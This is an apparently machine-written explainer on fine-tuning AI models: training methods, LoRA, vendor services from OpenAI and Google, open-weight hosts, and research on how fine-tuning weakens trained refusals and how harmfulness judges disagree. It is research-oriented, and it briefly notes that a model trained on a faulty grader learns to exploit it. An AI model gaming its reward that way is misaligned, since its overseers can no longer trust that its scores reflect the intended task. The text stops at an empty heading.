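# Fine-tuning open-weight and closed-weight AI models: who can do it, what vendors support, and what it does to safety training

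## What does fine-tuning change in a model, and where do its safeguards sit?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on its discharge letters so that new drafts follow its format. Anyone can download some models and fine-tune them, while others stay on a company's servers and the company runs the training for its customers. The developer has usually already trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can weaken that behaviour, sometimes unintentionally.

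A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn a text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes the weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Developers set them in two stages. In pretraining, the model goes through billions of tokens of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a text fluently, but it hasn't been trained to answer questions or decline them. That training comes in the second stage, post-training. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as an extensive effort to align the model's behaviour with human preferences.

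*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three steps that post-training followed for some years. The developer first trains the model on good example answers. The model then writes pairs of answers, people mark the better one in each pair, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To teach refusals, the developer includes harmful requests among the prompts and treats a refusal as the good answer. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat got its guardrails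 from this sort of training on safety data.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's replacement for plain refusal training. The model first learns from examples that reason about a written policy. It then learns from a reward that credits helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity. A model trained this way may give a partial, harmless answer where an older one would have refused. But its safety training is still stored in the weights, which fine-tuning changes.

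### Who can touch the weights

An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and alter. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, are an example. Someone who has the files can choose the training data, the training method, every setting and what, if anything, to run alongside the model.

The vendor keeps the weights of a closed-weight model, including after fine-tuning, and users reach the model only through a service. Where the vendor offers fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues describe how it works. The user uploads a dataset, the vendor trains the model on it in a private environment, and the user gets an address for querying the tuned model. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the user cannot change the model's architecture, the quantity that training minimises or the optimisation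 process. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, they could control only one setting, the number of passes through the data. Vendors now differ in the methods they offer, but users still influence the tuned model mainly through the data they supply.

### Three training methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the plainest. The user supplies prompts with the answers that the model ought to have given, and training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the loss is

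$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training therefore works hardest on the places where the example departs from what the model would have written anyway. The sum runs over the user's examples and nothing else, so if they include no harmful requests, the loss does not register whether the model still refuses them.

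In preference tuning the user supplies two answers to each prompt and marks one as better. The common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised to get the effect of RLHF without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model as it stood at the start. Let $q_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed the probability of the preferred answer, and $q_l$ the same factor for the other answer. The loss for one pair is

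$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log q_w - \log q_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start of training, the model and its copy give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens relative to the starting point, even if both lose probability, so long as the rejected one loses more.

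In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the user supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a loop in which the model generates several answers to a prompt, the grader gives each a numerical score, and the service updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can be a simple function that checks a sum, or another language model that follows a rubric. RFT closely resembles the last step of the developer's RLHF, with the user's grader in place of the reward model. If the grader checks only the sum, the score doesn't measure safety, just as the SFT loss doesn't.

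### LoRA: training an add-on instead of the whole

Any of these methods can update every weight in the model. For a large model that is expensive, and each tuned version is then as big as the original. Most users instead meet low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. A model keeps most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin ones, $B$ and $A$, whose product has the same shape as $W$:

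$$W' = W + BA$$

In practice, a constant scales the product. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$, called the rank, is small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as $r(d + k)$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many.

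The savings can be much larger. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. They start $B$ at zero, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original on the first step. After training, a user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add it to $W$ permanently.

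An adapter can weaken the effect of the developer's safety training even though $W$ never changes. While the adapter is attached, the model computes with $W + BA$, and its response to a harmful request depends on the sum. Detaching the adapter restores the starting model, including its refusals.

### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Refusals are a safeguard inside the weights, so fine-tuning can alter them. A later section covers how little fine-tuning this takes, and why. Vendors also filter inputs and outputs, monitor usage, and suspend accounts. These system-level safeguards are software and procedures separate from the model, so a user's training run does not change them.

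Anthropic's current flagship shows how much can depend on this outer layer. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model, released with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 automatically handed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

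Protection of that kind survives fine-tuning only while the vendor runs the tuned model and keeps the protection switched on. Open-weight models may have no outer layer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some developers will need to add safeguards to match the system-level protections in OpenAI's service. It is called a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems. Someone who downloads the weights can add a filter or leave it out. Without one, the model's only safeguard is the refusals trained into its weights, and fine-tuning acts directly on those.

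### How researchers measure the loss of safety

In the usual experiment, researchers give the same set of harmful requests to the starting model and the tuned model, and a judge, more often another AI model than a person, decides which answers are harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers the judge scores as harmful. Some studies instead count every request that the model fulfils rather than refuses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured both and found the second figure generally higher, because a model can give a safe answer without refusing.

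Qi and colleagues wrote 330 such requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. They gave GPT-4 the vendor's policy, the request and the model's answer, and it scored the answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it complies fully). Only a 5 counts towards their harmfulness rate, so an answer that contained plainly prohibited content but did not directly fulfil the request would score 4 and not be counted.

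They also ran four other tools over the same outputs, and the results varied widely. The table shows the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that each tool flagged, before fine-tuning and after one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Tool | What it looks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | No stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" | 11.21% | 44.55% |
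| GPT-4 judge | Full compliance with a prohibited request | 5.50% | 31.80% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Mainly toxic or explicit content | 0% | 1.81% |
| Detoxify | Mainly toxic or explicit content | 0% | 0.61% |
| Perspective API | Mainly toxic or explicit content | 0% | 0.30% |

So the same model, giving the same answers, is unsafe on almost half of the requests or on practically none. The gaps have ordinary explanations. Instructions for fraud can be perfectly polite, and a toxicity detector passes them. The keyword search errs in the other direction. Asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, one model wrote an article concluding that the evidence shows no link. It contained no apology, so the search flagged it, while the GPT-4 judge gave it the best score. (The bottom three rows bear on system-level safeguards too. A vendor who had relied on one of those tools alone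 to screen this model's answers would have caught very few of the ones that GPT-4 marked as full compliance.)

The GPT-4 judge looks the most sensible of the five tools, and most later studies use a model as judge in some form, but such judges also make mistakes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that small changes, such as a different writing style in the answer, could raise the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by as much as 0.24. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two widely used judges across 25 models and found substantial disagreements, so at least one of the two must often be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported the worst results, with judges doing only slightly better than chance on average when checked against 6,642 human labels. But most of the prompts were engineered to break a model's defences, and people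 labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so the easy cases, flat refusals, were largely missing. Judges probably do better than chance on plain requests to a tuned model, but the audit doesn't show how much better.

Fine-tuning can also make safety scores hard to interpret in a way that is rare in ordinary testing. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and it learned the format so thoroughly that it also answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, marked many of those letters as unsafe. Their most accurate version of the model had a harmfulness rate of 48.74%, compared with 27.01% for the starting model, but some of that increase may well come from meaningless letters that the classifier counted as harmful. Results also depend on the test prompts. After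 training on school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

How much fine-tuning appears to weaken a model's safeguards also depends partly on chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each training run five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the order of the data and similar details). Their harmfulness score is the share of requests that a model fulfils, and in the most extreme case it was 0.73 after one run and 0.82 after another. Most studies train each model once, which leaves this variation unmeasured. Fraser and colleagues also found that raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, made their Llama models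 look worse on average but had no discernible effect on their Mistral models. Still, the score rose substantially above the starting model's in every combination of model and general-purpose dataset they tried.

All this makes it risky to compare rates from different studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for such comparisons. The two numbers must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their analysis covers attacks through prompts, not fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, took their test requests from Qi and colleagues but used a different judge,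 a classifier that returns a yes or a no. A 30% rate in both studies would not describe the same amount of harm. The most reliable comparison is within a single study, between the starting model and the tuned model, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings for both. Even then, it helps to read some of the answers, as the case of the single letters shows.

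## What can users fine-tune on closed-weight models today?

Fine-tuning options for closed-weight models vary by vendor and changed a good deal during 2026. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Google has extended its service to newer Gemini models, though apparently not yet to Gemini 4, the latest generation.

### OpenAI

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to supervised fine-tuning in 2023. It later added newer models, preference tuning by DPO, and reinforcement fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it notified developers that it was winding down what it calls its self-serve fine-tuning platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the page where the company announces what it will switch off, gives three dates:

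- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning could not start.
- From 2 July 2026, organisations that had not queried a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer create training jobs.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers lose the ability to create them too.

Existing tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their starting models, regardless of these dates. On 22 April, two weeks before the wind-down notice, OpenAI had set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and the older babbage-002 and davinci-002. It recommends a replacement for each, such as GPT-5.4 mini for a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5 for a tuned GPT-4. These replacements are general models without the customer's tuning, so customers who switch have to recover the old behaviour through prompts or do without it.

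The date that matters for a tuned model is its shutdown date, which may differ slightly from the base model's. The wording of OpenAI's notice is a little confusing on this point. OpenAI writes that tuned models will run until their base models are "deprecated", but elsewhere on the same page it counts a model as deprecated from the day it announces the retirement. Read strictly, that would mean tuned models stop months before their base models, which doesn't match the actual dates. GPT-3.5 Turbo and its tuned versions share the date of 23 October, while the tuned versions of babbage-002 and davinci-002 got 25 days more than the originals.

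It is less clear which models the remaining customers can still train. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. If so, the October shutdown left reinforcement fine-tuning without a starting model about eleven weeks before the final date, and only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini remain for supervised fine-tuning. As of August 2026, OpenAI had not announced a shutdown for either. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act faster. Tuned versions of the two should therefore keep running until at least February 2027, after the last training job.

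OpenAI's notice gives no reason for the wind-down. OpenAI says the April retirements, a separate decision, will improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. On the forum, one user guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power and might bring fine-tuning back once it had more. Another wondered whether newer models would follow instructions well enough to make tuning unnecessary. Either could be true, but neither user cites a statement from the company. The notice doesn't mention misuse or safety, so it would be wrong to present the wind-down as a response to the risks of fine-tuning.

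Customers who train a model in the final weeks also have to test it elsewhere. OpenAI's Evals platform, which runs a model through a fixed set of tests, is due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and close on 30 November. OpenAI directs users to Promptfoo, another testing tool.

### Google

Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses through a service now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Its fine-tuning offer grew quickly in the second half of 2026, as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record:

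| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 20 May | Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in preview with limited support |
| 15 June | Reinforcement fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash, in preview |
| 22 June | Supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.5 Flash, in preview |
| 19 October | Supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite |
| 20 November | Supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

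Vendors call a feature "generally available" once it has left its trial stage, or preview. Google is making supervised fine-tuning generally available sooner after a model's release. It took five months for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on 19 May, and eleven weeks for Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on 2 September.

All of these are Flash models, Google's faster and cheaper line. Between 13 October and 18 November Google released four Gemini 4 models, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Its release notes cover details as small as the office file formats these models accept, but no entry up to 23 November announces tuning for any of them. Google announced each earlier step there, so Gemini 4 probably can't be tuned yet. The notes don't mention tuning for a Gemini 3 Pro model either. In December 2025 Google Cloud still listed limits for tuning Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is a step back for some customers.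 A customer who needs one of Google's most capable current models has to use it untuned.

Google Cloud describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a version post-trained for cybersecurity, and offers it only to customers on an approved list. Google does this training itself, and customers don't choose the training data.

### What Google's customers can set

For supervised fine-tuning, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The user can then change three settings:

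- the number of epochs, which are complete passes through the data;
- the adapter size, which determines how many new weights the service trains;
- a learning-rate multiplier, which makes each update larger or smaller than Google's recommended value.

Google advises leaving all three alone for a first attempt. The service can also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different stages of training, and the user can query each one separately. If the model starts to memorise its examples in the later passes, the user can go back to an earlier copy.

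For preference tuning, the adapter size can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. In December 2025, supervised fine-tuning had the same limits for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a maximum of 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size is probably the rank $r$ of a LoRA adapter, in which case an adapter of size 16 has sixteen times as many trainable weights as one of size 1. A larger adapter can learn a more complex task, though it needs more data and takes longer to train.

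Google Cloud set generous data limits for fine-tuning Gemini 2.5. A training file could be up to 1 gigabyte and contain up to 10 million text examples, or 300,000 examples that included other media such as images or audio. Each example could be up to 131,072 tokens long. The limits for Gemini 3 may differ. Text datasets would usually reach the file size limit first, since 10 million examples fit into a gigabyte only if they average 100 bytes, or about one short sentence each.

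Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, which Google calls thinking, before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to skip this step when the training examples contain only prompts and answers. Google therefore suggested turning thinking off, or down to its lowest level, for tuned versions of models that support it. A customer who tunes a reasoning model this way gets faster and cheaper answers on the trained task, but may lose some of the model's reasoning.

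Preference tuning accepts only text. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends first running supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, then continuing from that checkpoint with the full pairs. The DPO loss can fall even while both answers become less likely, so the supervised stage first makes the preferred ones more likely. For billing, Google counts the prompt twice and each answer once, so a 1,000-token prompt with two 200-token answers comes to 2,400 tokens. It is unclear which current models support preference tuning. The release notes since 19 May 2026 announce supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3 models, but not preference tuning.

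Reinforcement fine-tuning gives the user the most influence over what the model learns, because the user writes the reward function (Google's name for the grader). Since 15 September 2026, users have been able to set up these jobs in Google's web console and try the reward on sample prompts before paying for a full run. This check is useful because a model trained on a faulty grader will learn to exploit the fault. According to Google Cloud, the method works with text, images, audio and video, and trains the model at either a minimal or a high level of thinking. A job can also start from a model the user has already tuned with supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning. As of June 2026, only Gemini 3.5 Flash supported reinforcement fine-tuning, and no later release note mentions another model being added.

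### What a tuned model costs to run

Customers pay once to train a model, then pay to run it for as long as they use it. For supervised fine-tuning, the training charge is based on the number of tokens in the data multiplied by the number of epochs. From Gemini 3 onwards, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's price for every request to a tuned model.

The 50% surcharge weakens a usual argument for fine-tuning, which is that it saves money. Google Cloud's overview of tuning methods lists lower running costs among the benefits, because a tuned model no longer needs long instructions and worked examples in every prompt. With the surcharge, the prompt has to shrink a lot before the customer saves anything. Suppose a request has a 3,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and an output token costs six times as much as an input token (an illustrative ratio). The request costs as much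 as 3,000 + 6 × 500 = 6,000 input tokens. If tuning cuts the prompt to 1,000 tokens, the cost is 1.5 × (1,000 + 3,000) = 6,000, so removing two-thirds of the prompt only breaks even, before counting the cost of training. The surcharge also applies to the answer, so customers with long answers will find it hard to save money this way. They would need a better reason to tune, such as higher quality on the task. A tuned small model may also replace a larger one that costs much more.

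Google Cloud customers with heavy traffic can reserve capacity in advance through Provisioned Throughput, which has been generally available for supervised fine-tuned models since 4 November 2026. Google Cloud warns that a tuned model can use up the reserved capacity faster, in proportion to its higher price.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and other vendors

Anthropic has offered much less. In 2024 Amazon opened supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model now several generations old, through Bedrock, its service for running models from several companies. Google Cloud also sells Claude models. Its release notes list nine new ones between 28 May and 9 November 2026, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.2, with no tuning announced for any of them. Those notes don't cover what Amazon offers now, but anyone planning to tune a Claude model can check Bedrock's current list to see whether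 it includes newer models and whether Claude 3 Haiku is still available.

Microsoft sells OpenAI models through a separate service, Microsoft Foundry, which has its own retirement schedule. OpenAI addressed its wind-down notice to users of its own platform and didn't mention Foundry. The three dates therefore don't show whether fine-tuning has ended or will continue on Foundry.

Amazon has also run fine-tuning services for its Nova models, as have Mistral and Cohere for their own models. Descriptions written in 2024 or 2025 are unreliable for any of these services, because OpenAI's and Google's changed a lot in a few months of 2026.

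### When the starting model retires

A Google tuning job gives the customer an endpoint, which is an address in their account where they send prompts. Since 2 November 2026, customers have been able to copy a tuned Gemini 3 model to Google's global region, but the copy stays inside Google's cloud. The tuning instructions don't describe any way to download the model.

Even if customers could download their adapter, it wouldn't help them much. An adapter is only the $BA$ in $W + BA$, and it does nothing without the starting model's weights $W$, which the vendor keeps. For the same reason, a tuned model can't outlive its starting model for long. The vendor has to keep the whole starting model running to serve even one customer's tuned model. Some developers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but they have to negotiate that with its sales team.

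Customers can't transfer their tuning to the next model. Google Cloud says customers who tuned an older Gemini version must run a new tuning job for the newer one. Its continuous tuning feature doesn't remove this requirement. According to Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models*, the feature adds data or training passes to an existing tuned model, which is still based on the older version.

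A vendor may schedule a tuned model's shutdown before customers can tune a successor. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, an April 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a customer described running a production service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had scheduled that model's shutdown for 17 June, and no Gemini 3 model could be tuned yet. Google released a tuning preview for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with limited support, four weeks before that date and one for Gemini 3.5 Flash five days after it, but neither is a Pro model. A customer in that position could have spent months preparing data and tests for a successor without knowing which model it would be.

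A closed-weight model may be retired soon after it becomes tunable. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the model's retirement date as 19 May 2027 or later. A company that waited until supervised fine-tuning became generally available, on 19 October 2026, can count on only seven months of use. Google may well keep the model running longer, but it hasn't promised to. After retirement, Google Cloud permanently deactivates a model, and requests to it typically return an error.

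The customer keeps the training data, any grader, and any tests. These are worth storing carefully because the next tuning job will need them. Google suggests trying the newest model untuned first, since it may already be good enough. If the customer tunes again, the result is a new model that needs new safety tests. Fraser and colleagues found variation between repeat runs on one starting model, so there is little reason to expect the old model's safety score to hold on a different one.

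The table sets out OpenAI's and Google's offers as of late November 2026.

| Vendor and models | Method | Status | What the user can set | What the user cannot get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, by one user's account | SFT | Closed to new customers since 7 May 2026; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 | Training data, number of passes | The weights; a transfer of the tuning to a newer model |
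| OpenAI: o4-mini, by the same account | RFT | Shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for the model and its tuned versions | Prompts, grader | The weights; any use of the tuned model after shutdown |
| Google: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite, 3.1 Flash Lite | SFT | Generally available, 3.8 Flash since 20 November 2026 and the others since 19 October | Training data, epochs, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier, choice of checkpoint | The weights; a tuned Gemini 4 or Gemini 3 Pro, as far as Google has announced |
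| Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash | RFT | Preview since 15 June 2026 | Prompts, reward function, level of thinking | The weights; the same method on newer models |
| Google: Gemini models, none from Gemini 3 announced since 19 May 2026 | Preference tuning | Offered as of August 2026 | Pairs of answers, adapter size | The weights; training on images, audio or video |

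## What can users fine-tune on open-weight models, and who supports them?

Users can fine-tune any open-weight model that fits on the hardware they can get, with any training method, and they can normally keep the result. They can train on their own computer, rent larger machines, or pay a hosted service to do the training. These services work much like Google's service for Gemini, except that customers can usually download the tuned model. The main obstacle is size, because the largest open models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

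### How much memory training takes

Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than the weights alone. A common setup uses 16-bit weights and an algorithm called Adam, which decides how far to move each weight. It takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that rounding doesn't swallow small updates;
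- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of recent gradients and one of their squares.

A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 8 × 16 = 128 gigabytes (GB), and one with 70 billion needs 1,120 GB. Both figures leave out activations, the intermediate results that the computer stores while it processes each batch of text. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in data centres, has 80 GB of memory, so the smaller model needs at least two H100s and the larger one at least 14.

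LoRA avoids most of this, because the frozen weights need no gradients, precise copies or averages. The user can also compress the frozen weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, each, a combination called QLoRA. This reduces them to about 4 GB for the 8-billion model and 35 GB for the 70-billion one. The adapter still needs 16 bytes for each of its own weights. Together AI, a company that trains and runs open models for customers, says LoRA trains 0.1% to 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. At 1%, the totals come to about 5.3 GB and 46.2 GB before activations. A good gaming card can often handle the smaller model, and a single H100 can often handle the larger one. The compression loses some precision, and 4-bit files are slightly larger than these figures because they also store scaling factors.

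### Training on one's own or rented machines

Someone who runs the training program can change any part of it, including the loss, and has the tuned model's files on their own disk. For example, they could add a term to the loss to keep the tuned model close to the original.

Free libraries supply most of the code. TRL, from Hugging Face (the main site for sharing open models), covers supervised, preference and reinforcement training. Unsloth reduces the memory that training needs, and FSDP and DeepSpeed split a model across several GPUs. Another library, torchtune, has ready-made recipes for full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA. Modular, an AI software company, describes torchtune as suited to people who want to customise everything.

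Renting machines gives the user the same control with more memory. Databricks, which sells cloud software for data and AI, publishes worked examples. One trains all the weights of Qwen3-8B on a single machine with eight GPUs. Another trains a LoRA adapter for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on eight H100s, and a third fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B on four machines with eight H100s each. At 16 bytes per parameter, that last model needs 432 GB, which would fit on six H100s, but the example uses 32. The extra GPUs presumably provide memory for activations and speed up training, so the 16-byte estimate is best read as a minimum.

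### Hosted services

For a hosted service, Tinker gives users unusually close control over training. It comes from Thinking Machines Lab, the company of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, the user writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, while Tinker's GPUs do the heavy computation. The program calls four basic functions, which generate answers from the current model, compute gradients, update the weights and save progress. In reinforcement learning, the user's code also scores the answers.

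Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, but users can download any checkpoint they have saved. They can also merge the adapter into the starting model's weights with a function that Thinking Machines Lab provides.

Together AI offers a simpler set of options. The user uploads data and chooses supervised or preference training, then LoRA or full fine-tuning. The largest models support only LoRA. Users can also fine-tune a Hugging Face model that isn't on Together's list, and they can download the result as an adapter or a complete set of weights, depending on the model and method.

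A fine-tuned model is also easier to check if users can download the result. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts Together's downloadable adapters with OpenAI's tuned models, which users can access only through OpenAI's service. If a researcher publishes an adapter, others can load it onto the same starting model and repeat the tests.

Google's managed tuning covers 24 open models, including its own Gemma models and versions of Qwen, Llama and GLM, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Google offers supervised fine-tuning and, for eight of the models, distillation, in which a larger model writes the example answers. Depending on the model, Google allows training of all the weights, only LoRA, or either. Most of the models accept examples of up to 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth of the limit Google set for Gemini 2.5.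 Google saves the tuned weights in the customer's cloud storage, and the customer can run them elsewhere.

Fireworks, another host, may offer more extensive fine-tuning of large models than Together does. According to a preview announcement attributed to Fireworks, it offers full fine-tuning of models from Qwen3 8B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5.

Customers who fine-tune an open-weight model on a hosted service may not be able to download the result. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older "classic" version of its Foundry portal, rules out downloading models fine-tuned for serverless use, where Microsoft runs the hardware and charges by the token. Amazon has offered fine-tuning of some open models, such as Llama, through Bedrock. Customers who want to keep the weights can check either service's export terms before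 paying for a run.

### Which models people can tune in practice

The table applies the memory calculation to some of the main open-weight models of 2026. The last column names a host that has offered to tune each model, though hosts change which models they tune.

| Model | Total parameters | Full training, before activations | Weights alone at 4 bits | Hosted tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 432 GB | 13.5 GB | Google Cloud |
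| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 496 GB | 15.5 GB | Google Cloud |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 1,872 GB | 58.5 GB | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 6,352 GB | 198.5 GB | Together AI |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 10,736 GB | 335.5 GB | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | 16,000 GB | 500 GB | Together AI |

People with a single good GPU can train adapters for the first two models. An adapter for gpt-oss-120b might just fit on one H100, but eight leave more room. Fine-tuning larger models is realistic mainly for hosted services and well-funded organisations. Together AI notes that trillion-parameter models don't fit on a single machine, and that one hardware fault can waste hours of training. GLM comes in large and small versions. Microsoft's catalogue lists GLM-5 at 744 billion parameters, while Google tunes the small GLM 4.7 Flash. Mistral also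 publishes models small enough for a single GPU, and Stanford RCpedia lists Mistral among the families Together tunes.

Most of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but all of the experts still have to fit in memory. In a copy of Tinker's January 2026 price list on SkillsMP, a third-party site, training Qwen3-8B cost $0.40 per million tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly four times as many parameters but cost $0.36, because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. At the Qwen3-8B rate, three passes through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1.20.

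A user with a narrow task may not need a large model, and a small one is cheaper to fine-tune. Exa, a search company, used Tinker to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions that require evidence from several web sources. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the model's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 83.9%, while a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 77.4% with the same search tools and no fine-tuning. The test had only 200 questions and the example comes from the vendor's showcase, so other users may see smaller gains.

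Some developers also publish the pretrained version of a model, from before post-training, usually with "Base" in its name. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* listed Base versions of several Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1, as well as pretrained Llama models, but listed gpt-oss only in post-trained form. The lab recommends Base models only for research or for users who will do all the post-training themselves. A Base model hasn't been through the developer's refusal training, so it has no trained refusals for fine-tuning to weaken. Whoever turns it into an assistant has to do the safety training too.

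Developers now publish fairly thorough instructions for fine-tuning their open-weight models. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face and that the model could already be fine-tuned on Tinker. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook* has more than 20 tutorials, covering loss functions, DPO, RLHF and how to export the weights. OpenAI has published a recipe for fine-tuning gpt-oss with Hugging Face's libraries, although it is shutting down the fine-tuning service for its closed models.

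### What the licences allow

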